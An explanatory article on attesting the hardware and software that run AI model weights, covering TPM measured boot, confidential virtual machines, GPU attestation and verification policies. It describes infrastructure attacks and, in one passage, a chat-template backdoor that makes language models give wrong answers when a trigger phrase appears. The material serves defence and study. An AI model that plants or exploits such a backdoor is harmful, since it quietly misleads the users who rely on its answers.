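# Attestation of the hardware and software that AI models run on

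## What must be checked before an AI model runs on a machine

Attestation is a machine's signed report of its hardware and software state, made for another party to check. That party is usually elsewhere on a network, so engineers often call the process remote attestation. The technique is not specific to AI. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an overview from the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the example of a bank whose systems transact only with machines known to be in a good state. AI companies are interested in attestation because a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, often have to be kept on computers that someone else runs.

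Suppose a developer has trained a model, and a hospital wants to run it in its own data centre so that patient records never leave the building. The developer encrypts the weights and ships the file. NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors (GPUs) that do the bulk of such models' arithmetic, publishes a reference design for this arrangement. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as already using its hardware to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. *CloakLM* (2026) explains why weights travel this way. Training tends to happen on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, but inference (running a finished model) is spread over rented processors and shared data centres, and the same weights stay in use for millions of requests.

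Encryption protects the developer's weights only until the model has to run. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, explains that a model cannot run without full access to its weights, inputs and outputs, and that methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow at this scale. The key therefore has to go to the hospital's server at some point, and whoever controls that server may then get the weights. NVIDIA calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk a model provider faces. The hospital is also worried, because the developer's software will handle its patients' records.

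### The layers of an AI server

The developer needs to know many things about the server, because it is a stack of components, most of which can read or alter the components above them.

The checks start with the motherboard's firmware, the code that starts the machine before any operating system loads. They also cover the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart, reconfigure and update the server remotely, even when the power is off. An attacker who controls the BMC can keep access to the server through a complete reinstallation, without being seen by security tools on the host. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team, starting from a compromised controller, changed a server's boot settings, reached a command line on the host without any user's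 credentials and showed that it could turn off Secure Boot, the feature that restricts a machine to signed start-up code.

Many of these controllers are poorly guarded. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Lava found 36,872 of them reachable from the public internet, and that 24,650 of those released password-derived data before login. A GPU rental company was among those affected. In August 2026 the researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in controllers from eight vendors. By his figures in Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, an attacker can now get into roughly one in three controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, and several of the flaws can lead to control of the host.

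The host system runs above the firmware and consists of an operating system and a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the host's administrator can read the memory of every virtual machine without breaking in, and so can copy weights and prompts while the model is using them. In the hospital's case, the administrator is on the hospital's staff.

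The virtual machine loads its operating system and programs from a single image. An attacker who substitutes a different image gets the weights directly, because the developer's key then goes to a program the attacker chose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that the correct image could be started in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch it run.

The GPU's firmware, and the driver through which the rest of the machine controls the GPU, matter because model weights are held in GPU memory while the model runs. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack open to someone who can already run a program on the GPU. In under 20 seconds, the researchers could read and change anything in GPU memory and then take control of the host. They cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to about zero,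 with almost no effect on speed, by editing one instruction in a widely used NVIDIA library. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* reports that they also extracted language-model weights. The test machine had a workstation card, not a data-centre GPU, so the result is better evidence of what an attacker could gain at this layer than of how exposed large AI servers are.

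The next thing to check is the serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. It handles the weights, requests and responses unencrypted, so a flaw in it can expose them all. The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in SGLang, a popular serving program, that could let a malicious model file run an attacker's code on the server.

The weights can be the wrong ones. The likely culprit is an operator who saves money by deceiving customers, running a cheaper model under an expensive model's name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that sell access to well-known models ("shadow APIs"), found such substitution widespread among the services it tested.

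The last thing to check is the configuration, which is easy to overlook. A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects, and one common file format stores it in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters only the template. When a chosen trigger phrase appeared in a user's message, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average across eighteen models; without the phrase, the models behaved normally. The attacker doesn't need access to the server, only a victim who downloads the altered file. Checking only the weights would miss the change. Checking the whole file would reveal it if the checker knew what the original contained, but for many files on public model hubs, nobody publishes that information in a form others can verify.

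### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

Attestation uses hashes to compare a machine with what it should look like. A cryptographic hash function turns any file, whether a page of settings or hundreds of gigabytes of weights, into a short number of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. In attestation, the hash of a piece of code, firmware or configuration is called a measurement, and the measurement expected from an approved version is called its reference value.

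A bare hash from a suspect machine is weak evidence, because a compromised server can send whatever hash the checker expects. Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by another party, that a given key belongs to a given device or organisation. That party's key may need a certificate too, and so on in a chain that ends at a key the checker has stored in advance and accepts without further proof, usually the chip manufacturer's.

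Checking the machine requires a similar stopping point. Each layer of software can measure the next one before starting it (the following section explains how), but nothing comes before the first component to measure it. This component is the root of trust, the hardware component with the built-in key, and the rest of the check assumes that it is trustworthy. Birkholz and colleagues define roots of trust as the components that a manufacturer has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. Attestation therefore moves trust from the hospital's administrators to the chip makers.

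Knowing that the right software started is not enough if the host's administrator can still read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this with a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine is not supposed to read or change. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only for computation. A TEE may enclose a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's design for the hospital's situation combines a confidential virtual machine with a GPU that has its own protected mode. The slowdown is modest. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of the encrypted link between processor and GPU at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70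 billion.

Running a model in a TEE shrinks the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The base no longer includes the host's operating system and hypervisor, but it still includes the virtual machine's image, the GPU's firmware and the serving software. A flaw like the one in SGLang is therefore as dangerous inside a TEE as outside.

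Sources disagree about whether such enclaves withstand physical attack. RAND repeats a digital-asset company's claim that they are tamper-proof against physical access. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, however, lists physical attack among the threats the design does not protect against, along with side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) and a corrupt administrator of the key-release service. NVIDIA's list is the better guide, because a vendor has good reason to claim this protection if its product offers it. The survey likewise describes TEEs as built to resist software attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes adding physical protection with a tamper-resistant module around the whole accelerator, which would attest to its condition before receiving any weights, but that hardware is still a research project.

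### Who sends what to whom

RFC 9334 is informational and prescribes no particular protocol, but it provides names for the parties that apply to any hardware. The attester is the machine being examined, here the hospital's server. The verifier is the service that checks the attester's evidence. The relying party, here the developer's key server, acts on the result. An endorser, typically the chip manufacturer, vouches for the hardware with certificates, and a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. One organisation may fill several of these roles. For example, the developer who built the virtual machine's image can also publish its reference values.

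In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a request for the hospital's key goes roughly as follows.

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The server gathers measurements of its processor, GPU and virtual machine, and binds them to the nonce under signature. This package is the evidence.
3. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturers, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values. Unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a revoked certificate leads to rejection.
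4. The verifier issues its conclusion, which in RFC 9334 is the attestation result. It may be a plain yes or no, or a fuller description of the machine.
5. The key server applies a policy of its own to that result and, if satisfied, sends the key into the protected virtual machine over an encrypted channel.

The nonce prevents an attacker from resending a good answer recorded earlier. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that a matching nonce proves only that the machine signed the evidence recently. The measurements in the evidence may date from the last time the machine started, and the machine may have changed since.

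Step 4 does not specify how the verifier's conclusion reaches the relying party, and RFC 9334 describes two patterns. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to any relying party that asks for it. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result.

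The passport suits a machine that deals with many services, because the verifier only has to check the machine once. But the machine may become untrustworthy while it still holds a valid result, so each relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept. A background check produces a new result for each request, but every request has to wait for the verifier, and the relying party handles evidence that may contain sensitive details about the machine. The background check seems better for releasing a key to valuable weights, because this happens rarely and is hard to undo. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers (packaged programs that run inside a confidential virtual machine) uses a background check, in which the key service receives the evidence and has an attestation service validate it.

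In both patterns, the relying party depends heavily on the verifier. Someone who can edit the verifier's reference values or policy without being noticed can make a compromised machine pass while every signature remains valid.

### Genuine, expected, and entitled

Two of the uses that Birkholz and colleagues list for attestation matter here. The first is protecting machine-learning models from attackers, including the customer who owns the device. A manufacturer releases a model, or the key to it, only after the device has passed attestation. The second is network assessment, in which operators want trustworthy reports of the hardware and software on their machines, for purposes that include inventory summaries. The first use concerns a single machine at the moment of a request, while the second concerns a whole fleet. The developer needs both, because deciding whether a server can have the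 key means answering three questions.

Attestation is designed to check whether the hardware is genuine and whether the software is the expected software. NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that a GPU is real and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. A matching measurement shows that the code is the approved code, but the approved code may still have a security flaw.

The third question is whether this machine should have access. A competitor could buy the same model of server as the hospital, install the same image and produce flawless evidence. RFC 9334 gives the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. This check is important for model weights because someone with a machine in their own basement can attempt the physical attacks that a TEE may not withstand.

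Attestation helps a little with the third question, because the key that signs the evidence can identify an individual device. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that an owner store the keys of its own machines in the verifier, or run its own endorser that vouches only for those machines. Either way, the owner needs to know which machines it has, and this information comes from an asset inventory, the maintained record of an organisation's machines, components and software and the state they are in. An access rule then sets out which of those machines, in what verified condition, may receive a given resource, such as the key to the hospital's copy of the model.

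## How a server measures and signs its own software

The evidence about a server has to come from the server itself, whose software may have been altered. Designers therefore require that before each piece of software lets the next piece run, it hashes that piece and stores the hash where that piece can't change it. An altered program's hash is then recorded before the program runs.

Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small device whose root of trust is start-up code in read-only memory. When the device powers on, this code hashes the bootloader (the program that finds and loads the operating system) and then starts it. The bootloader hashes and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can then do the same for applications.

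A server has more layers. *Attestation Security*, part of the manual for the open-source attestation system Keylime, gives an example in which the baseboard management controller loads the processor's microcode and the main firmware. The firmware then hashes the bootloader, and the chain continues as before. The manual counts the controller as a root of trust, which seems too trusting because many of these controllers are poorly guarded. An attacker who can make the controller load altered firmware controls the first program that does any measuring, and that program can record correct-looking hashes for everything after it.

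### Secure boot and measured boot

With Secure Boot, the firmware checks that an authorised vendor signed the bootloader before starting it, and halts if not. Measured boot hashes each piece of software before it runs but doesn't block any of it. A remote verifier uses the hashes to decide whether the software is acceptable.

A server can use both Secure Boot and measured boot, which helps because measured boot can reveal an attack that Secure Boot allows. An attacker can install an old bootloader with a known flaw, and Secure Boot will accept it because the vendor's signature is still valid. According to Keylime's manual, this has worked in practice and is hard to fix, since revoking the signing key would leave many machines unable to start. Measured boot reveals the swap because the old bootloader has a different hash from the current one. The manual therefore recommends checking that hash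 against a list of up-to-date bootloaders instead of relying on Secure Boot. The measurements also show whether Secure Boot was on, which matters if an intruder can switch it off through the management controller, as NVIDIA's security team did.

### The register rule

The hashes go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small piece of security hardware that began as a separate chip and is now often built into the main processor (Thomas, Schmalz et al., *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, 2026). A TPM protects signing keys and has a set of registers, each the size of one hash. The current standard, TPM 2.0, defines 24 registers (Sasaki, Ishikawa et al., *PRA-TLS*, 2026).

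Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. openSUSE's *Remote Attestation with Keylime* explains that a reboot returns each one to a known value, usually all zeros or all ones, and that from then on software can only extend it:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function, and || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The result replaces the register's old value, so one register can stand for a list of any length. Since each value depends on the one before, a program that runs later can't remove or move an entry without restarting the machine.

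The rule is easier to follow with small numbers, so this example replaces the hash with new = (7 × old + m) mod 101, where m is the measurement and "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. The register starts at 0. The right half of the table shows what happens when someone alters the kernel, which changes its measurement from 30 to 31.

| Component | Original measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with altered kernel | Register afterwards |
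|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 30 | 13 | 31 | 14 |
| Start-up settings | 45 | 35 | 45 | 42 |

The change is detectable because the final value is 42 instead of 35, even though the last measurement was the same. The order of measurements also affects the final value, so measuring the kernel before the bootloader would give 84.

This toy rule is not secure. An attacker who has altered the kernel only needs to make the start-up settings measure 38 instead of 45 for the register to end at 35 again. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a value that would return the register to the expected result.

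### The event log and the signed quote

A register value such as 35 doesn't reveal on its own which programs ran, so the firmware and bootloader also keep an event log, which lists each item they measured and its hash. The log is an ordinary file that an intruder can edit. To check it, the verifier starts from the register's initial value, applies the rule to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the value in the TPM.

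Suppose the altered kernel ran, and the attacker changed its log entry from 31 to 30. The verifier's calculation gives 35, but the TPM holds 42, so the verifier rejects the log. If the attacker leaves the log alone, the calculation gives 42 and the log passes. The verifier then looks up 31 among its reference values and finds no approved kernel with that measurement.

The verifier learns the true register value from a quote, a statement of selected register values that the TPM signs with its attestation key. The TPM also has an endorsement key, which the manufacturer permanently embeds in it, according to SUSE's guide to remote attestation. The manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key lets the verifier confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.

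The certificate doesn't identify the server that contains the TPM. According to Keylime, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the standard, left this out on purpose. The standard requires some link between the TPM and its machine but provides no built-in way to make one. An owner can use a separate certificate that contains the device's serial number, if the manufacturer issued one, or keep its own record of its machines' keys.

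A matching log shows that nobody edited it after the fact, but the TPM doesn't check whether the entries were true. The log is therefore reliable only if the firmware correctly recorded what it measured. *Not Discrete Enough* (2026) shows, on a laptop and a workstation, that someone with physical access to a separate TPM chip can defeat measured boot.

Even when firmware is trustworthy, its reference values can be hard to obtain. Under the Trusted Computing Group's recommendations, a firmware change should alter register 0 or 1, and a bootloader change should alter register 4. But *TPMSpy* (2026), which tests measured boot systems, reports that hardware vendors typically ship closed firmware without documenting how it uses the TPM. Its experiments comparing two firmware versions could require only that at least one register value differ. An operator without that documentation can record the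 values of a machine believed to be good and watch for differences, but this would miss a fault present from the start.

### Keeping evidence fresh

The verifier sends a nonce for the TPM to include in the signed data, because otherwise a quote from last month would pass all these checks. In the protocol of Sasaki and colleagues, which attests a single application, the signed field contains a hash of the nonce joined to the application's own hash, so an attacker can't attach a new nonce to an old measurement.

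Each check that uses a nonce needs a message in both directions, and the verifier has to remember every nonce it has issued. A nonce can also expire too early. Intel (2026) warns users of its verification service that this can happen because the service passes GPU evidence to a separate NVIDIA service that may be slow, and recommends that client software retry.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. A machine can sign a timestamp along with its measurements, so the verifier doesn't have to send anything first, but this requires a trustworthy clock. Many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to accept the time from the host they are supposed to be protected against. The other option is an epoch ID, a value that a central distributor periodically sends to machines and verifiers. Machines include the latest ID in their evidence, and a verifier accepts evidence with a recent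 one. The verifier doesn't have to keep a record for each machine, but it should accept a few of the latest IDs, or it will reject uncompromised machines whose messages arrive late.

A nonce seems the natural choice for releasing a model's key, where one extra message hardly matters, while epoch IDs make more sense for routine checks on thousands of machines. With any of these methods, the server's software could still change just after the server signs.

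### Device identity in layers

Many components in a server are too small or too cheap to have their own TPM. The Trusted Computing Group has another scheme for these, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), in which a component's keys depend on the code it runs.

The chip leaves the factory with a unique secret. At power-on, the hardware hashes the first code that will run, derives a new secret from that hash and the original secret, and blocks access to the original until the next restart. That code receives only the new secret and uses it to generate a key pair that serves as the device's identity. Before starting the next layer of software, it hashes that layer, derives a secret for it in the same way, and signs a certificate containing the layer's public key and hash. Each layer can repeat these steps for the one after it.

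If someone alters a layer, the altered version receives a different secret and can't reproduce the old keys. The verifier follows the certificates from the manufacturer upwards and reads each layer's measurement. Birkholz and colleagues mention this kind of certificate as a way to carry evidence in network protocols that already exchange certificates.

A legitimate update also changes the keys, so designers keep the first layer small. That way it rarely needs an update, and the device's identity stays the same.

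### Measuring a confidential virtual machine at launch

The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine long after the server starts. The model's developer has no reason to trust the hypervisor, so the processor measures the virtual machine.

On AMD processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, the hypervisor supplies the initial memory page by page. A small security processor on the same chip adds each page's contents and position to a running hash, which becomes final at launch. In TDX, Intel's equivalent, an Intel-signed software module computes the hash, and the processor isolates that module from the hypervisor. TDX also has four registers that the virtual machine can extend after launch, in the same way that a TPM's registers are extended. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so operators who want to record later stages can run a virtual TPM, which imitates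 a TPM chip in software, inside the protected memory.

The virtual machine can then obtain a signed report containing its launch hash and a short field that it fills in itself. The field can hold the nonce and a hash of a public key whose private half never leaves the virtual machine. Thomas and colleagues describe the result as a record, authenticated by the processor, that links the initial image to a key. In the hospital's case, the developer can encrypt the model key with that public key so that the hospital's administrators can't read it as it passes through their network. This protection depends on the report being genuine, and a later section covers forged launch measurements.

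The launch hash may cover only the virtual machine's firmware. With measured direct boot, it also covers the kernel, the temporary file system used during start-up, and the kernel's start-up options. The launch hash doesn't cover the disk holding the serving software unless those options include a hash of the disk for the kernel to enforce.

A virtual TPM can fill the gap, but only if it is trustworthy. According to Keylime, nobody certifies virtual TPMs, and using one that runs in a cloud provider's hypervisor requires trusting the provider. Inside a TEE, a single report from the processor should cover both the virtual TPM and the firmware that sends it measurements. The verifier also has to link each quote to one virtual machine, because a hypervisor can clone a virtual machine together with its TPM.

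Some TEEs, such as Intel's older SGX, enclose only part of a program. Sasaki and colleagues point out that a malicious application can then call a genuine protected program, whose evidence will still be valid. They propose a background program that hashes the calling application when it makes the call and has the TPM sign the result. Their security analysis assumes that an attacker can't modify the kernel after boot.

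### Measurement after boot

An ordinary server may run for months between restarts, and its boot measurements don't cover the programs it starts in that time. Linux can measure these with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *TPM-Attest* (2026), which uses IMA to catch cheating in computer games, explains that when the kernel loads a program or shared library into memory, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to a log and extends register 10 of the TPM. The log also contains a combined hash of registers 0 to 7, which ties it to the preceding boot. Thomas and colleagues also configure IMA to raise an error when a sensitive program's hash differs from the required one.

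Keylime uses these logs to check servers continuously. An agent on each server collects the IMA log and a TPM quote, and a separate verifier requests them at intervals. The verifier's policy is essentially a list of approved files and their hashes. If a file on the server has changed or is missing from the list, Keylime marks the server as failed. The operator can then cut it off, for example by revoking the keys it uses for network and disk encryption.

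*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers ran an unlisted script on a server. Keylime detected violations of this kind in under a second. IBM has used Keylime on its cloud hardware, but for boot measurements. According to Peters and Almasi (2021), who work at Red Hat and IBM, each machine has to pass before it runs any customer's work, and the checks continue afterwards.

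However, IMA's log can miss some of what a server runs. In February 2025 the researcher Nicholas Wang wrote to the Linux developers about problems found in experiments with Keylime. IMA normally logs a file only once per boot, so if a long-running server replaces a vulnerable program with a patched one and somebody later runs the old version again, IMA adds no new entry. When a user passes a script to an interpreter, IMA may also record only the interpreter and not the script.

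That second hole is a problem for AI servers because much of the software that serves models is written in Python, an interpreted language. IMA can measure every file that a program reads, but Wang suspected that this would be unmanageable and far too slow. In the 2019 experiments, however, compiling a Linux kernel did not take noticeably longer under a policy that measured every file the administrator account read. The harder problem is probably writing the policy, since somebody would have to decide which of those files are code and which are harmless data.

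IMA is also part of the kernel, so it can't be relied on once an attacker controls the kernel. Researchers have extended IMA since 2004, but *PDRIMA* (2025) observes that the extensions still depend on an uncompromised kernel. Thomas and colleagues add a tool that repeatedly checks the running kernel's data structures and the paths its code can take. They reason that an attacker may get in through an unknown flaw, but has to alter the kernel in one of a fairly limited number of ways to stay there. Their full set of checks slowed the system by about 1.3%. The test system filtered email between two networks, so the slowdown on a busy model server could be different.

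### False alarms from ordinary updates

A security update replaces files, and the new files have new hashes. A verifier whose list of approved hashes predates the update cannot distinguish a patched server from a compromised one. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) says that this makes monitoring unreliable because of a "high amount of false positives".

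Published accounts of these false alarms tend not to give a rate. In a 2025 case study of Keylime, Ruffin and colleagues confirmed experimentally that unexpected operating system updates make attestation fail. They also found five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA, and they reduced both problems by generating the policy dynamically. Bugs can cause false alarms too. Red Hat fixed one that made a server fail attestation after opening many measured files in quick succession, because Keylime's verifier processed the growing log incorrectly.

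According to Ozga and colleagues, it is difficult in practice to give the verifier the new hashes before each update. Packages depend on one another, installation scripts change settings in ways that vary with the order of installation, and urgent patches arrive unpredictably. Signing each file would let the verifier accept any file with a trusted signature, but Linux distributions had not adopted the proposals to do so.

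Their own solution is a server that sits between the machines and the software repository. It rewrites packages so that installing them has a predictable result, and adds signatures that the verifier can check. This worked for 99.76% of the packages in the main and community repositories of Alpine Linux, a small distribution, and made the repositories 3.6% larger. The 99.76% figure doesn't measure how many false alarms the method prevents. The server also holds a signing key that every machine accepts, so its designers run it inside a TEE.

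False alarms can waste time and weaken security. An operator who is tired of them can tell Keylime to ignore whole directories, and an attacker can then hide programs there. A confidential virtual machine that serves only one model can avoid much of this trouble. Its developer can build a fixed image, publish the reference values and replace the whole image at each update, so nothing inside it should change between launches.

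### What a matching hash leaves open

Vulnerable code can still match its expected hash. Every server running the flawed version of SGLang, for instance, would have produced the expected measurement. The remedy is to remove a version from the reference values once someone finds a serious flaw in it, so the list needs maintenance for as long as the server is in use. Firmware flaws raise the same problem on hardware that no longer receives updates.

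A launch measurement also doesn't detect later changes in memory. After a program starts with the right hash, an attacker can take control of it through a malicious request without changing any file on disk. A TEE doesn't prevent this. Thomas and colleagues note that Linux inside an SEV or TDX virtual machine is just as vulnerable to malicious input and rootkits (malware that hides in the kernel) as Linux running directly on the hardware. Their threat model also includes an attacker who restores the original components before the next check.

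Frequent checks after boot give an attacker less time to work unnoticed, but they can't undo the release of a key. If the hospital's server fails a check after it has decrypted the weights, the developer can refuse to send it anything more, but can't delete any copy of the weights that the attacker has already made.

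## Checking the processor and the GPUs as one system

A confidential virtual machine's launch measurement covers only what the processor loaded into that machine's memory. To run a large model quickly, the virtual machine has to send the weights and the users' prompts to a GPU, a separate device with its own memory and firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by IBM and Ohio State University, notes that the GPU can compute only on code and data that it holds unencrypted. The study assumes an attacker who controls the host and can install other firmware on the GPU, detach it or assign it to a different virtual machine. None of these changes would alter the processor's launch measurement.

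A report from the GPU isn't enough either, because someone who takes over the virtual machine can read the weights before they reach the GPU. Intel describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE, because the GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine to establish trust and manage the flow of data. NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore works only with a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

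Data travels between the processor and the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in devices, where the host's administrator may be able to read or alter it. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, therefore encrypts the data and puts it in an area of ordinary memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, where a firewall on the chip blocks the host's access. The driver and the GPU need shared keys for this, and the virtual machine must verify that it shares them with a genuine GPU.

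### Attesting one GPU

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU at the factory. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only a small security processor on the chip, called SEC2, can use this key.

When the GPU powers on, it starts several controllers in order, and each must run firmware signed by NVIDIA. According to an NVIDIA engineer cited in the study, the order is an external security chip (on servers that have one), the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor and then SEC2. Some of this firmware comes with the driver and passes through unprotected memory to reach the GPU. The host could alter it there, but the signature check would then fail.

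The driver next opens a session with the GPU under the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted channels to them. According to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the driver and the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret over a line that others can read.

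The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from this secret. For an H100, a data-centre GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, they derive 44. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 belong to the eight engines that copy data. Each engine has four keys, one for each combination of direction and software level (the operating system's kernel or ordinary programs). The hypervisor can't read these keys, and the GPU destroys them when it resets. A different GPU swapped in later wouldn't have the keys and couldn't decrypt the traffic.

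A verifier, which in the study is a program inside the virtual machine, then collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU. The attestation certificate contains the public key for checking the GPU's reports, and the device identity certificate identifies the individual GPU. The driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates, which link the GPU to NVIDIA. The verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also uses an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

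The GPU signs its reports with a key that it derives by mixing its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. The factory key signs the certificate for this derived key. One result defined in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* is whether the firmware identifier in this certificate matches the one in the report.

The signed report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference integrity manifests, files of permitted values signed by NVIDIA. It checks the manifests' signatures and certificates, then compares each measurement with the permitted values. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

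An old version of the firmware will pass this lookup by matching its own manifest, unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest. A developer who wants to exclude versions with known flaws has to set a minimum version as well.

If everything matches, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state, and the GPU starts to accept programs. The model developer shouldn't treat this state as evidence that the checks passed, because altered software in the virtual machine could presumably set it without running them. The developer needs the signed results, and the launch measurement to identify the software that collected them.

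### What outsiders can inspect

Gu and colleagues tested how well the finished arrangement keeps the host out. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but its software didn't yet support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine.

The researchers wrote a program that imitates a hostile administrator and reads the whole 16-megabyte window through which the host reaches the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a non-zero value. With it on, the figure fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, and nearly all the others returned zero. The firewall therefore hides most of the registers, but the scan can't show whether the remaining 1,042 fields are harmless, because NVIDIA doesn't publish what they do. The researchers asked the company to explain why these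 fields need to stay readable.

They also examined six routes by which data move between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but leaves most of their metadata unencrypted in shared memory. Someone who controls the host could use this metadata to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The signals that report when a memory wipe has finished were also unprotected. The researchers reported all these flaws to NVIDIA. The flaws weaken the isolation, but they did not let the researchers bypass it to obtain the weights or forge an attestation report.

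The study gives the least detail about how weights and prompts reach the GPU, which is the route that matters most to the model's developer. They pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. The researchers could see which keys CUDA requested, but they couldn't confirm what it encrypts and had to reason about what it should encrypt.

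The GPU's firmware is mostly closed too. It wasn't even clear which controller produces the attestation report, since an NVIDIA talk named the Foundation Security Processor and the company's patents named SEC2. A matching measurement shows that NVIDIA released this version of the firmware, but outsiders can't read the code to check whether it does what NVIDIA says. By contrast, the developer of a virtual machine's image can publish its source code, so that others can rebuild the image and check its hash.

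### Composite attestation

Large models often need several GPUs, and the developer has to decide whether to release one key to the whole system. Composite attestation combines the evidence from all the components into a single judgement. *C8s* is a 2026 design for running confidential workloads on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines. In this design, trust starts with the processor, and each machine's combined report includes evidence from its GPUs.

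A developer who checks each report separately can easily get this wrong. Suppose the hospital's server contains eight GPUs, A to H, and another server contains a genuine GPU, X. The developer sends a nonce and receives eight reports, each with a valid signature, the right nonce and approved measurements.

| GPUs that signed the eight reports | Valid reports | Distinct GPUs | What the developer knows |
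|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A, A, A, A | 8 | 1 | Nothing about B to H |
| A, B, C, D, E, F, G, X | 8 | 8 | Nothing about H |
| A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | 8 | 8 | The state of all eight GPUs |

A policy that only counts valid reports accepts all three rows. The first could come from a bug that queries the same GPU eight times. GPUs B to H might then have outdated firmware or be running outside confidential mode, and the virtual machine would still send them parts of the model. Counting distinct device identifiers exposes this bug but not the error in the second row. To catch that error, the developer needs a list of the GPUs that belong in this server, or evidence that ties each GPU to the virtual machine.

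The result from Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, contains the information needed for a stricter policy. In Intel's sample, each GPU has its own entry with a unique device identifier, and all the entries contain the same nonce. The result also includes an overall true-or-false value, which Intel recommends as the main field for a pass-or-fail decision. A policy that checks only this value relies on the verifier to detect duplicates, and the verifier can't determine which GPUs the hospital owns unless someone supplies that information.

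The policy also has to check each GPU's mode. NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode that keeps encryption on but leaves the performance counters readable. NVIDIA disables these counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a program is doing.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a fuller check for Hopper servers with eight GPUs. The tool counts the GPUs and the NVSwitches, the chips that route data between GPUs, and confirms that each is set up for confidential computing. It attests the GPUs and then the switches, checks that they are connected in the expected arrangement, and only then sets the GPUs to ready. The switches need attestation because, on Hopper, data pass through them unencrypted. The tool can also load evidence from a file instead of collecting it from the devices. This is convenient for testing, but the file can verify the GPUs now in the server only if the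 evidence includes a new nonce and the expected device identifiers.

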